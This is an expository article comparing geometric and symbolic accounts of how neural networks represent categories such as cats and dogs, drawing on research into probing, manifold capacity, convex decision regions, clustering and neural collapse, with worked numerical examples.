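# Geometric and symbolic accounts of how neural networks represent categories such as cats and dogs

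## What it means for a network to have a category of cats

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the multipliers by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. With enough labelled photographs, such a network learns to tell cats from dogs without a programmer defining either animal.

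Researchers describe what a neural network has learned in two ways. On the geometric account, the network gives every animal a position in an abstract space, with cats in one part and dogs in another. On the symbolic account, the network contains a discrete unit for "cat", somewhat like a word, which can combine with other units according to rules.

### From photographs and sentences to points

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A square image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each consisting of many neurons. A neuron's activation depends on the sum of the activations that feed into it, each multiplied by a weight (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Usually the neuron also applies a nonlinear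 function to this sum, for instance by replacing any negative total with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

An activation vector is the ordered list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes each layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the photograph and a third for the detectors applied at every position. Early layers responded to edges and later ones to parts of objects. In a photograph of a Labrador retriever, detectors for floppy ears contributed to the label. GoogLeNet had several of these, for slightly different degrees of droop, lengths and surroundings, so "floppy ear" only roughly describes what any one of them detects.

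Text needs an extra step at the start. Software cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a learned vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer then adds something to each token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write this as

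$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the result of adding it. The MLP term then transforms each token's vector separately. So the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about money and one about a river, even though it starts from the same table entry in both.

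An activation vector of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A vector of 768 numbers, a common size, is a point in an activation space with 768 axes, one per neuron. As in two dimensions, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Researchers also compare vectors by the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to other points. A direction is a fixed vector, and researchers hope that moving along it changes one property, such as the length of a snout.

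If someone photographs one dog from every angle, the resulting points should trace out a smooth, curved shape, which mathematicians call a manifold. The philosopher Jun Otsuka (2024) points out in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* that two points on a curved surface can be near each other in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

### One category, stated twice

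Suppose someone scores animals from 0 to 10 on snout length and ear pointedness. The average cat scores (2, 9) and the average dog scores (8, 4). A new animal scores (4, 7). Its distance from the average cat is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, about 2.8, and its distance from the average dog is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}$, which is 5. If we classify animals by the nearest average, the new animal is a cat.

The same person could instead have written a rule that an animal with a short snout (below 5) and pointed ears (above 6.5) is a cat. The new animal passes both tests, so the answer is the same.

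A Pomeranian, a small dog with a short muzzle and upright ears, scores (3, 8). It lies 1.4 from the average cat and 6.4 from the average dog, and it passes both tests in the rule, so both methods wrongly classify it as a cat. Adjusting either method won't help much, because a real cat could have the same two scores, but a third measurement would. The biggest difference between a trained network and this toy example is that training determines what the network measures. Otsuka notes that cognitive scientists have to choose in advance the features by which they compare objects, whereas the axes of a learned space emerge from training and usually have no specific meaning.

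The two methods are also more alike than they look. The points equally far from both averages form a straight line, on which the ear score equals 1.2 times the snout score plus 0.5. Choosing the nearest average is therefore the same as applying the rule "if a point is above the line, call it a cat; otherwise, call it a dog." A single neuron can compute this rule. With a weight of 6 on the snout score, a weight of −5 on the ear score and an added constant of 2.5, its total is 30.5 for the average dog and −30.5 for the average cat, and the bend turns the negative total into zero. The weights are the average dog's scores minus the average cat's, so they give the direction from the average cat to the average dog.

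The two methods disagree about some animals. For example, a long-nosed cat at (6, 9) is closer to the average cat than to the average dog but fails the snout test. This disagreement is only about where the boundary lies, and moving a threshold would settle it. The toy example gives no reason to think that the category is really a region rather than a rule, or the reverse.

### Regions and prototypes

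In the geometric account, a category is a region of activation space. Membership comes in degrees, since a point can lie deep inside the region or close to its edge. Similar categories lie close together, so cats are nearer to dogs than to lorries.

Psychologists had this picture long before anyone could check it in a large network. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) asked students to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. She used dogs to explain the task, writing that to her a retriever or a German shepherd was "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so. The 209 students in the analysis then rated members of categories such as fruit, birds and furniture. Rosch was arguing against the view that categories have sharp boundaries and that all their members belong equally. In the same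 year, *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested an explanation of typicality, that the most typical members share the most attributes with their own category and the fewest with others, and found high correlations supporting it.

Prototype theory turns this into a procedure. An animal counts as a cat if it resembles the prototype of a cat, for instance the average of past cats, more than it resembles any other prototype. This is the nearest-average method from the toy example. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch distinguished the finding that people judge some members of a category more typical than others from claims about the role of prototypes in mental processing and learning, for which she saw little evidence. Similarly, a researcher can always compute the average of a cluster in a network, but that doesn't mean the network compares anything with it.

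Otsuka credits the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors with the point that gerrymandered or scattered regions should not count as categories. In Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a category must be convex, meaning that anything on the straight line between two members is also a member. In the toy example, the nearest-average method always produces convex categories because it divides the sheet with a straight line. The animals that the two-test rule rejects do not form a convex region. Animals at (2, 6) and (6, 10) both fail the rule, but the animal halfway between them, at (4, 8), passes. Researchers can also measure convexity in a real network.

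### Three claims inside the word "symbolic"

The other tradition starts from definitions. On what psychologists call the classical view, the mind represents a class by one summary description. All birds, for example, would share a description, with no separate entries for robins and chickens (Smith and Medin, 1981). Every member of the class meets all the conditions in the description, and nothing else does. Early AI programs called expert systems took a similar approach, applying rules to facts that human experts had supplied.

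*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives a strict definition of the symbol systems this tradition is about. A symbol system consists of tokens with arbitrary shapes. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, combine and recombine these tokens by shape alone, not meaning. Simple tokens form composite strings, and the whole system can be interpreted systematically. Harnad's example of something that doesn't qualify is a thermostat, which behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" although that rule isn't written anywhere inside it. By this standard, the single neuron in the toy example also only behaves as if it followed the rule about the line.

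Harnad considers all eight parts of his definition necessary and warns that a weaker sense of "symbolic" is just metaphor. He may be right philosophically, but an all-or-nothing standard is not very useful for experiments on networks. It is easier to test three of the ideas behind the definition separately.

A category is discrete if it is either present or absent, with little in between. If a network represents "cat" discretely, its representation should switch suddenly at some point as a photograph of a cat is gradually morphed into one of a dog. A gradual change in the representation would be evidence against discreteness.

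Arbitrary form means that a unit's shape carries no information about what it stands for. For example, the word "cat" looks more like "car" than like "lion". If a network's category vectors had arbitrary form, the distance between two of them would be unrelated to how alike the animals are. Of the three, arbitrary form conflicts most directly with the geometric account.

Combination by position means that the same unit can fill different places in a structure, and its place affects the meaning of the whole. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that adding up the words' vectors gives the same total for both sentences, so a network that distinguishes them must also represent who is chasing whom.

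A network could pass one of these tests without passing the others. One common way of feeding words to a network represents each word in a vocabulary of 10,000 as a list of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 in that word's slot and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are discrete, and their form is arbitrary. Every word is equally far from every other, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "lorry". But nothing in the vectors marks a word's position in a sentence. Another network might give cats and dogs similar vectors that shade into each other, and still have a systematic way of attaching either one to the role of subject or object. Evidence that a network's representation of "cat" switches on abruptly is therefore not evidence that the representation combines with others as words do. Philosophers disagree about whether a vector that passed all three tests would be a symbol.

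### A unit for the category, or only links

A further question is whether the category needs its own place in the network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, drew the alternatives as two diagrams in his 2008 essay *Neural Categories*. His examples are invented objects called "bleggs" and "rubes". A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium, while a typical rube is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium.

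The first diagram links every property directly to every other and has no unit for "blegg". When the network receives "furred" and "egg-shaped", activation spreads along the links until the network settles into a stable state in which "glows" and "contains vanadium" are also active. The category "blegg" is just a state that the network tends to settle into. The second diagram links each property only to a central unit. Activation passes through that unit from the observed properties to the unobserved ones in a single step.

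The central unit mainly reduces the number of links. Five properties need ten links in the first design and five in the second, while a hundred properties need 4,950 and 100 respectively. The first design may also oscillate before it settles, and it can count evidence twice, when "glows" strengthens "contains vanadium", which then strengthens "glows". However, it handles some exceptions better. If red objects never glow, even the furred ones that otherwise resemble bleggs, the first design can represent this with one strong negative link from colour to glow. Yudkowsky thought this advantage was small, since one rarely meets an animal halfway between a cat and a dog, and guessed that the brain is closer to the second design. Both diagrams are sketches from 2008 and do not describe modern trained networks.

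Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two designs, because both predict vanadium from fur and an egg shape. An intervention can, because silencing the central unit in the second design cuts every prediction that runs through it, while the first design has no such unit. Even a central unit would fall well short of a symbol in Harnad's sense, because nothing about it provides for combination by position.

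### Reading a network and editing it

The usual way to look for a category inside a network is a probe, a small second model that learns to predict a property from activation vectors. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The probe multiplies the activation vector $h$ by learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and applies a function $g$ to turn the result into a prediction. For cats and dogs, training the probe means looking for a flat boundary between two groups of points, like the line in the toy example. The researcher trains the probe on some photographs and tests it on others. Because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its accuracy with that of a probe trained on random labels.

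A probe's good score shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit computes the sum of the first two numbers, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the last number. The output is the second unit's value. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but changing that unit's value to 1,000 would leave the output at 9.

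Overwriting a unit to see what happens is a causal intervention: an edit to the network's activations, to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. There are several standard edits. A researcher can add a direction to an activation vector; in the toy example, adding (6, −5) to the average cat gives exactly the average dog. Or the researcher can erase a direction $w$, by subtracting from $h$ the part that lies along it:

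$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

With $w$ = (6, −5), the average cat and the average dog both move to about (5.2, 6.3), which removes the difference between them. A third option, activation patching, copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on a vision network that counts black shapes on a grid. Each of the network's 12 layers has a vector of 768 numbers for every patch of the image, plus one summary vector for the whole image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vector of a single object's patch with over 90 percent accuracy, but swapping such vectors between images left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the object patches did poorly, yet patching could change the answer. For example,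 replacing the vector of a square in a one-object image with the vector of the same square from a two-object image flipped the answer from 1 to 2. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish whether a vector affects the network's answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but this is one network trained on artificial images.

Language models show part of the same mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on most with the features that, when adjusted, most affect a model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the probe's features had little effect on the model's answer.

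For this reason, several philosophical treatments reserve the word "representation" for information that the system uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that the activations carry information about a property and that the system uses this information to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains, where information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if it never reaches the rest of the system. By this standard, a network has a category of cats only if something in its activations both distinguishes cats and affects what the network does next.

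Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing a direction changes nothing, the network may have held the same information elsewhere, and that if an edit does change the output, it may have disturbed several features at once. If adding a "dog" direction changes the label from "cat" to "dog", that is good evidence that the direction plays a part in the network's classification, but it doesn't show how much else in the network also distinguishes the two animals.

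## How an image classifier separates cats from dogs

Before the first layer, a photograph is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. Cats and dogs are badly mixed in this space because changing the pose or lighting usually moves a photograph further than changing the species. Suppose that in a row of six pixels, a cat's head appears as two bright ears with a dark gap between them, (0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 0), and a dog's rounder head fills the gap, (0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0). These two points are 9 apart. If the cat moves one pixel to the right, its row becomes (0, 0, 9, 0, 9, 0), which is 18 from the original cat but only 15.6 from the dog. A classifier that labels each row by its nearest example would therefore label the moved cat a dog.

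An image classifier can solve this with two operations. Convolution slides a small detector along the row and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. If the detector has weights of 1, −1 and 1 on three neighbouring pixels, the sum is 18 on a cat's ears and never more than 9 on a dog. Max pooling then keeps only the largest sum, which is 18 for both cats and 9 for the dog in either position, so any threshold between those values separates them. Real networks learn their detectors, pool over small neighbourhoods, and repeat these steps over many layers.

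The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox called this process "untangling" in 2007. They proposed that the brain's visual system takes categories that no flat boundary can separate and rearranges them in successive stages until one can. Researchers who study untangling use "manifold" loosely to mean all the points that a category produces, so the dog manifold includes the points for every dog in every pose.

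### How many categories a layer can hold

A flat boundary between two categories either exists or doesn't, so knowing that one exists gives little information about how well a layer has arranged them. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, developed a graded measure called manifold capacity. For a layer with $N$ neurons that represents $P$ categories, the categories are divided at random into two groups, such as cats and lorries against dogs and teapots. A flat boundary can completely separate the groups for nearly every division when $P/N$ is small, but for almost none when it is large. Manifold capacity is the value of $P/N$ at which this change happens.

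The easiest case is a category that is a single point, as if every photograph of a cat produced the same activation vector. Cover's counting theorem gives the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can make, provided the points have no special alignment:

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

There are $2^P$ ways to divide $P$ points into two groups. When $P = 2N$, the sum covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so a flat boundary can make exactly half of these divisions. With 2 neurons and 4 points, it can make 8 of the 16. As points are added, the fraction it can make falls from nearly all to nearly none, and this drop gets sharper as the layer grows. With 100 neurons, a flat boundary can make practically every division of 150 points, but fewer than one in a thousand divisions of 250. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 points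 per neuron, and categories that are spread out can't have a higher capacity.

At the other extreme, each category extends without limit in $D$ directions. The boundary then has to run parallel to all of them, or it would cut through a category. This uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions, and each remaining dimension can separate two categories. Solving $P = 2(N - PD)$ gives a capacity of $1/(D + \tfrac{1}{2})$. With 20 directions per category, a layer needs about 20 neurons per category, compared with half a neuron for points.

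Real categories lie in between, and Chung and colleagues described them by two numbers. For any one division, at most one point from each category determines where the best boundary goes. They called it the anchor point, and it moves when the division or the other categories change. The manifold radius $R$ is the typical distance of the anchor points from the category's centre, measured in units of the centre's own distance from the origin. The manifold dimension $D$ is roughly the number of independent directions over which the anchor points spread. For a ball, these are close to its ordinary radius and dimension unless the ball is very large. When $D$ is large and $R\sqrt{D}$ is well above 1, capacity is approximately

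$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

Take a dimension of 20. With a radius of 1.4, capacity is $1.51/20$, or about 0.076. With a radius of 0.8, it is $2.56/20$, or about 0.128. So shrinking the categories reduces the requirement from 13 neurons per category to 8. (The approximation is slightly generous. The fuller formula from which Chung and colleagues derived it gives 0.070 and 0.114.)

### Cats and dogs inside AlexNet

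*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports these measurements for AlexNet and other image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The measurements used 50 categories at a time. In the main AlexNet test, each category included only the 10% of its photographs that the network classified most confidently.

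From the pixels to the last layer of features, the average radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, and the average dimension fell from above 80 to about 20. With these rounded figures, the formula gives about a sevenfold rise in capacity, from 0.019 to 0.128. The fall in dimension alone would raise capacity fourfold, and the fall in radius alone would raise it by a factor of 1.7, which fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that dimension mattered more. Dimension rose in some intermediate layers, though, and most of the gain in capacity came in the last few layers.

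The theory predicts a radius of $\sqrt{\pi - 1}$, about 1.46, for points assigned to categories at random. The starting radius was close to this, so the photographs of a single category were scattered through pixel space almost as if they had nothing in common.

Two controls indicate that the improvement comes from learning. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, capacity hardly rose from layer to layer. When the researchers used the trained network but shuffled the photographs' category labels, the geometry stayed the same across layers. They also replaced each category with a ball of the same radius and dimension and got nearly the same capacity, so radius and dimension largely determine how well the categories can be separated.

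A single operation often improved one measure of the geometry and worsened another. Setting negative values to zero usually shrank the radius but raised the dimension. Max pooling reduced both but usually made the centres of different categories more alike. Only whole sequences of operations, with trained weights, improved the geometry consistently.

### Categories that resemble each other

The original theory placed categories at random, but cats resemble dogs much more than they resemble trucks. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, extended it to categories that are correlated in two ways. Their centres can lie in similar directions, to a degree $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and they can vary along similar directions, to a degree $\lambda$. For spherical categories, the capacity is the same as for uncorrelated spheres with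 the radius

$$R_{\text{eff}} = R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\psi}}$$

Suppose the radius is 0.8 and the dimension 20, as in AlexNet's last feature layer. If the centres have a correlation of 0.5, the effective radius rises to 1.13 and the approximate capacity falls from 0.128 to 0.089. If the directions of variation also have a correlation of 0.5, the two effects cancel and the effective radius is 0.8 again. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart because shared features such as fur and four legs put them close together. But if turning the head moves both animals' points in the same direction, it doesn't move either animal's points across a boundary parallel to that direction. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Our Brains Classify Similar Objects?* compares this to a jar that holds more coins when they are stacked neatly.

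In a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the new formula matched direct simulations of capacity, while an earlier correction for correlated centres gave values that were much too high in the later layers.

Having cats near dogs makes it harder to separate cats from dogs but easier to separate pets from trucks. Closeness lowers capacity because capacity averages over random divisions of the categories, most of which cut across such natural groups. Cohen and colleagues found that the correlation between centres fell through the layers of trained AlexNet but not of the untrained copy. As the correlation falls, the positions of two categories carry less information about how alike the animals are. The representation thus moves closer to the arbitrary form of symbols, though the fall in correlation does not show that all information about similarity is lost.

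A network can get better at recognising species without losing track of pose. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, adapted capacity to quantities such as an object's size and position. Using recordings from macaque monkeys, they found that both were easier to read out from V4, an intermediate visual area, than from the raw pixels, and easier still from the later area IT.

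### Whether the regions are convex

In the last feature layer of a standard classifier, the region the network assigns to each category, such as "cat", is convex, as Gärdenfors's theory requires. This is true even if the network was trained badly. The network computes one score per category, each a weighted sum of the final features plus a constant, and picks the highest. Along a straight line between two points in that layer, the difference between two scores changes at a constant rate. So if "cat" scores higher than "dog" at both ends, it also scores higher everywhere in between.

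In earlier layers, a category's region may or may not be convex. Lenka Tětková and colleagues tested this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), using two measures. Euclidean convexity checks whether straight lines between members of a category stay inside it. Graph convexity replaces each line with the shortest chain of neighbouring data points. This allows for curved categories, since the average of a dog's activation vectors from the front and from the side may not represent any real dog. The researchers applied both measures to pretrained models for several kinds of data, then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a specific task. Categories that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning that the fine-tuned model recognised a larger share of their members.

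This partly supports the geometric account. It suggests that a category is a convex region, where any point between two members also belongs to the category, and that this arrangement is useful. But it doesn't rule out a symbolic account. The rule "short snout and pointed ears" also picks out a convex region, as does any list of thresholds that an animal must meet all at once. Convexity would count against an either-or rule, such as "flat face or pointed ears", which can join two separate regions under one label.

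### Clusters that nobody labelled

A boundary can separate two categories even if neither forms a compact cluster. For example, a line can easily separate two long parallel strips of points, but points at opposite ends of one strip are further apart than neighbours across the gap. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied clusters directly in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. One of their datasets had 17 broad categories, including "dog" and "domestic cat", each made up of four narrower ones. They trained networks on the broad labels only, ran a clustering algorithm on the activation vectors within each broad category, and checked whether the clusters matched the narrower categories.

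The clusters often matched the narrow categories poorly. In a preliminary test with the classifier VGG-16, labeling each image with the most common narrow category in its cluster gave the right answer for about 36 percent of images. The lowest possible score was 25 percent, because there were four equally common categories.

When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the narrow categories to broad ones at random, so that unrelated things shared a label, the hidden categories became much easier to recover. They argue that a network can recognise several kinds of dog by what they share, but has to learn separate features for things with little in common. On this view, the internal structure of "dog" depends partly on how similar the dogs in the training set are.

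The quality of the clusters also depended on the architecture. In ResNet-50 the clusters kept improving towards the end of the network, while in VGG-16 they were best in the first of the three fully connected layers. The best clusters in vision transformers were worse than those in ResNet-50. Changing the training objective from cross-entropy, the usual choice, to squared error did not change the clusters in most layers but made them worse near the end. Nguyen and Kornblith also used photographs of cat and dog breeds to test a network trained without labels. It produced purer clusters than networks trained with labels on smaller sets of images, but when the training images were the same, training with labels worked better for breeds. They did not vary data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), so their results don't show its effect.

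The clusters changed between training runs, which is perhaps the most awkward result for a simple geometric account. Networks that differed only in their random starting point scored about equally well but often grouped different images together. The main exception was the last few layers of the networks trained on randomly assembled categories. So it would be a mistake to treat a cluster of, say, sleeping dogs in one network as part of how such networks represent dogs. Relations between items seem to be more stable. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that separately trained networks give the same image incompatible coordinates but preserve the angles between related items well enough to translate one network's representations into another's without retraining either.

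### Whether separation favours geometry

This separation may not be evidence for the geometric account, because a symbolic account would predict it too. A classifier's last step draws flat boundaries, so a network that gets nearly every photograph right must already have separated the categories by some means. For example, a network could replace every photograph of a cat with one fixed code and every photograph of a dog with another, unrelated code, which is about as close to a symbol as a category on its own can get. In the theory of manifold capacity, each category would then be a point with a radius of zero, and the capacity would be 2, the maximum.

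The shapes of categories can carry information that classification accuracy does not. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained classifiers with a setting that controls how much the inner layers change. Accuracy on new images rose during training even when the weights barely changed, but capacity rose more in networks that learned more features suited to the task.

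Predicting a network's future performance is a harder test of geometry. Early applications of capacity theory relied on rough approximations, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out. Newer versions work directly from the data and add a factor called utility, between 0 and 1, which falls when a network compresses its categories more than separation requires. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) used dimension and utility to predict how well a network's features would work on categories it had never seen. They froze the features of public ImageNet classifiers that came in two versions, then trained a new linear classifier on each of nine other image collections.

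Among versions of the same network, the one with the higher dimension and utility usually did better. Choosing that version was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent, while choosing the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time. A lower dimension raises capacity for the categories a layer already represents, but a network that removes variation within those categories may lose distinctions that a new task needs.

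The rule did badly on the largest vision transformer. In separate tests with blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar categories, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. The results of Chou and colleagues also show that, for a collection of cat and dog breeds, the rule picked the better version in only 4 of 14 cases. This may be because most of the breeds were not new. Nguyen and Kornblith note that 25 of the collection's 37 categories also appear in ImageNet.

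The link between the dimension of a network's categories and transfer is better evidence than the agreement between capacity and the shape of categories, because that agreement follows largely from the mathematics. The link is still only a correlation, since nobody changed the dimension of a network's categories to see whether transfer changed with it. In most of these comparisons, networks that kept more of the differences between one cat's activation vector and another's had more useful features. This counts against the view that a category is just a code, because those differences would then be noise, and a network would lose nothing by removing them.

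## How further training turns clusters into evenly spaced points

Training a classifier usually continues after it labels every training photograph correctly. Training lowers the loss, a number that depends on how much probability the network gives to each correct label. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a 90 percent probability of being a cat, its answer is already right, but raising the probability to 99 percent still lowers the loss. Papyan, Han and Donoho examined this late stage in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They described a change they called neural collapse, in which the activation vectors for different cats became nearly identical in the last layer before the labels, and the categories moved to equal distances from one another.

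Papyan and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, including ImageNet. They tried 25 learning rates for each combination of architecture and collection, or 10 for ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks. They analysed the most accurate network from each combination. Each network made 300 or 350 passes, called epochs, through its training images.

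### What changes in the last layer

Suppose there are $C$ classes, where a class is a category with its own label. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation vector of the training photographs in class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all classes. As training continues, each photograph's vector approaches the average of its class, so the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the spread between them. The class averages also space themselves evenly. Measured from $\mu_G$, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches the same value:

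$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\ \to\ -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

Two classes end up on opposite sides of the centre, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For any number of classes, this arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

Neural collapse also affects the weights that turn the last layer's activations into scores. Each class's weights come to point in the same direction as its average activations. The network's decisions then come to match the nearest-average rule of prototype theory. Papyan and colleagues checked this on photographs the networks had not trained on, and the share on which the network and the rule disagreed fell towards zero.

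Two of the four parts of neural collapse follow from the other two. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the clusters have shrunk to evenly spaced points, the best final weights must line up with the class averages and the decisions must follow the nearest-average rule.

### A cat as far from a dog as from a truck

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes: aeroplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The columns of the following matrix give the evenly spaced arrangement for $C$ classes:

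$$M^\star=\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Each class's vector starts with a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting $1/C$ from every entry centres the vectors, and the square root stretches them to length one. In CIFAR-10, the cat vector has about 0.95 in the cat slot and −0.11 in each of the other nine. A real network may rotate or rescale this arrangement, or place it in a space with more dimensions, but the angles stay the same.

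With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees. The distance between two vectors of length one is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, which here is $\sqrt{20/9}$, or about 1.49. The cat vector is therefore as far from the dog vector as it is from the truck vector.

This even spacing gives the class vectors the arbitrary form that the symbolic account requires, because the distance between two of them no longer depends on how alike the things in the photographs are. Apart from rotation and scale, the class vectors in a fully collapsed layer match the lists of ones and zeros that represented the labels during training. But the layer also fits the geometric account unusually well, because each class has a prototype and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest one.

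However, Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the average cosine between centred vectors of equal length is always −1/(C−1), however they are arranged, so this average does not by itself show even spacing. For example, four classes could lie on a circle, with cats at 30 degrees, dogs at −30, trucks at 150 and ships at 210. The cosine is 0.5 between cats and dogs and −0.5 between cats and trucks, but the six pairs still average −1/3. The stronger evidence for even spacing is that the variation in cosine from pair to pair, which Papyan and colleagues also measured, approached zero.

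### Why the loss favours this arrangement

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If $s_c$ is the score for class $c$, the loss on a photograph of a cat is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\neq\text{cat}}e^{-(s_{\text{cat}}-s_c)}\Bigr)$$

Each term depends on how far the cat score leads one of the other scores. The exponential falls so steeply that the smallest lead accounts for most of the loss. With three classes, a lead of 6 over "dog" and 10 over "truck" gives a loss of about 0.0025, while leads of 8 over both give about 0.0007. So if the network can't increase its average lead, it can still lower the loss by making the leads equal. Dogs and trucks enter the formula in the same way, so confusing a cat with a truck adds no more to the loss than confusing it with a dog.

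Multiplying all the weights by a large number would also lower the loss. Training usually limits this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training then has to lower the loss by changing the directions of the network's vectors, and the best direction is the same for every photograph of a cat.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) gives a proof for a simplified model in which training can choose the last layer's vectors freely, as if the earlier layers could turn any photograph into any vector. With cross-entropy and weight decay, the loss is lowest only at the evenly spaced arrangement. At every other point where the slope is zero, the loss decreases in some direction, so training has no false minima to get stuck in.

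This model's obvious weakness is that it leaves out the photographs. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, partly fixed this by analysing whole networks together with their input data. They proved that every solution with the lowest possible loss (including the weight penalty) approaches full collapse as the depth of such networks increases. The theorem assumes classes of equal size and describes the best possible network, which ordinary training may never reach.

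### Cats merged with ships

If collapse were complete, the last layer would contain only the label of each training photograph. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, which put dogs with aeroplanes, cats with ships, frogs with automobiles, horses with birds, and deer with trucks. The new labels didn't indicate which photographs in the class "cat or ship" showed cats. A ResNet-18 trained on these labels collapsed by the standard measures, forming five evenly spaced clusters.

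Yang and colleagues checked whether the small amount of variation left inside each cluster reflected the original classes. For each merged class, they mapped the last-layer vectors onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and then used a clustering algorithm to divide the map into two groups. This produced ten groups without using the original labels, although the researchers did rely on knowing that each merged class had two parts.

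Next, they trained a linear classifier to predict these groups from the full last-layer vectors and evaluated it on CIFAR-10's test photographs. Because the groups had no names, they tried every way of matching groups to the ten original classes and reported the best score, about 93 percent. This is nearly as high as the same architecture scores when it trains on all ten labels.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the average squared distance between the original classes during training. The representations of cat photographs first moved closer to one another, and only later moved closer to those of ships. At the end of training, they were still closer to one another than to those of ships, even in a run of 1,000 epochs.

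In the opposite experiment, they split every class at random into two labels, so one cat might be labelled "cat A" and another "cat B". The network first formed ten clusters, one for each real class. By the end, training on these labels had separated the two halves of each class, but they were still closer to each other than to the other classes. This is more direct evidence against arbitrary form because it concerns the distance between labels. If that distance had nothing to do with resemblance, "cat A" would be as far from "cat B" as from "truck A".

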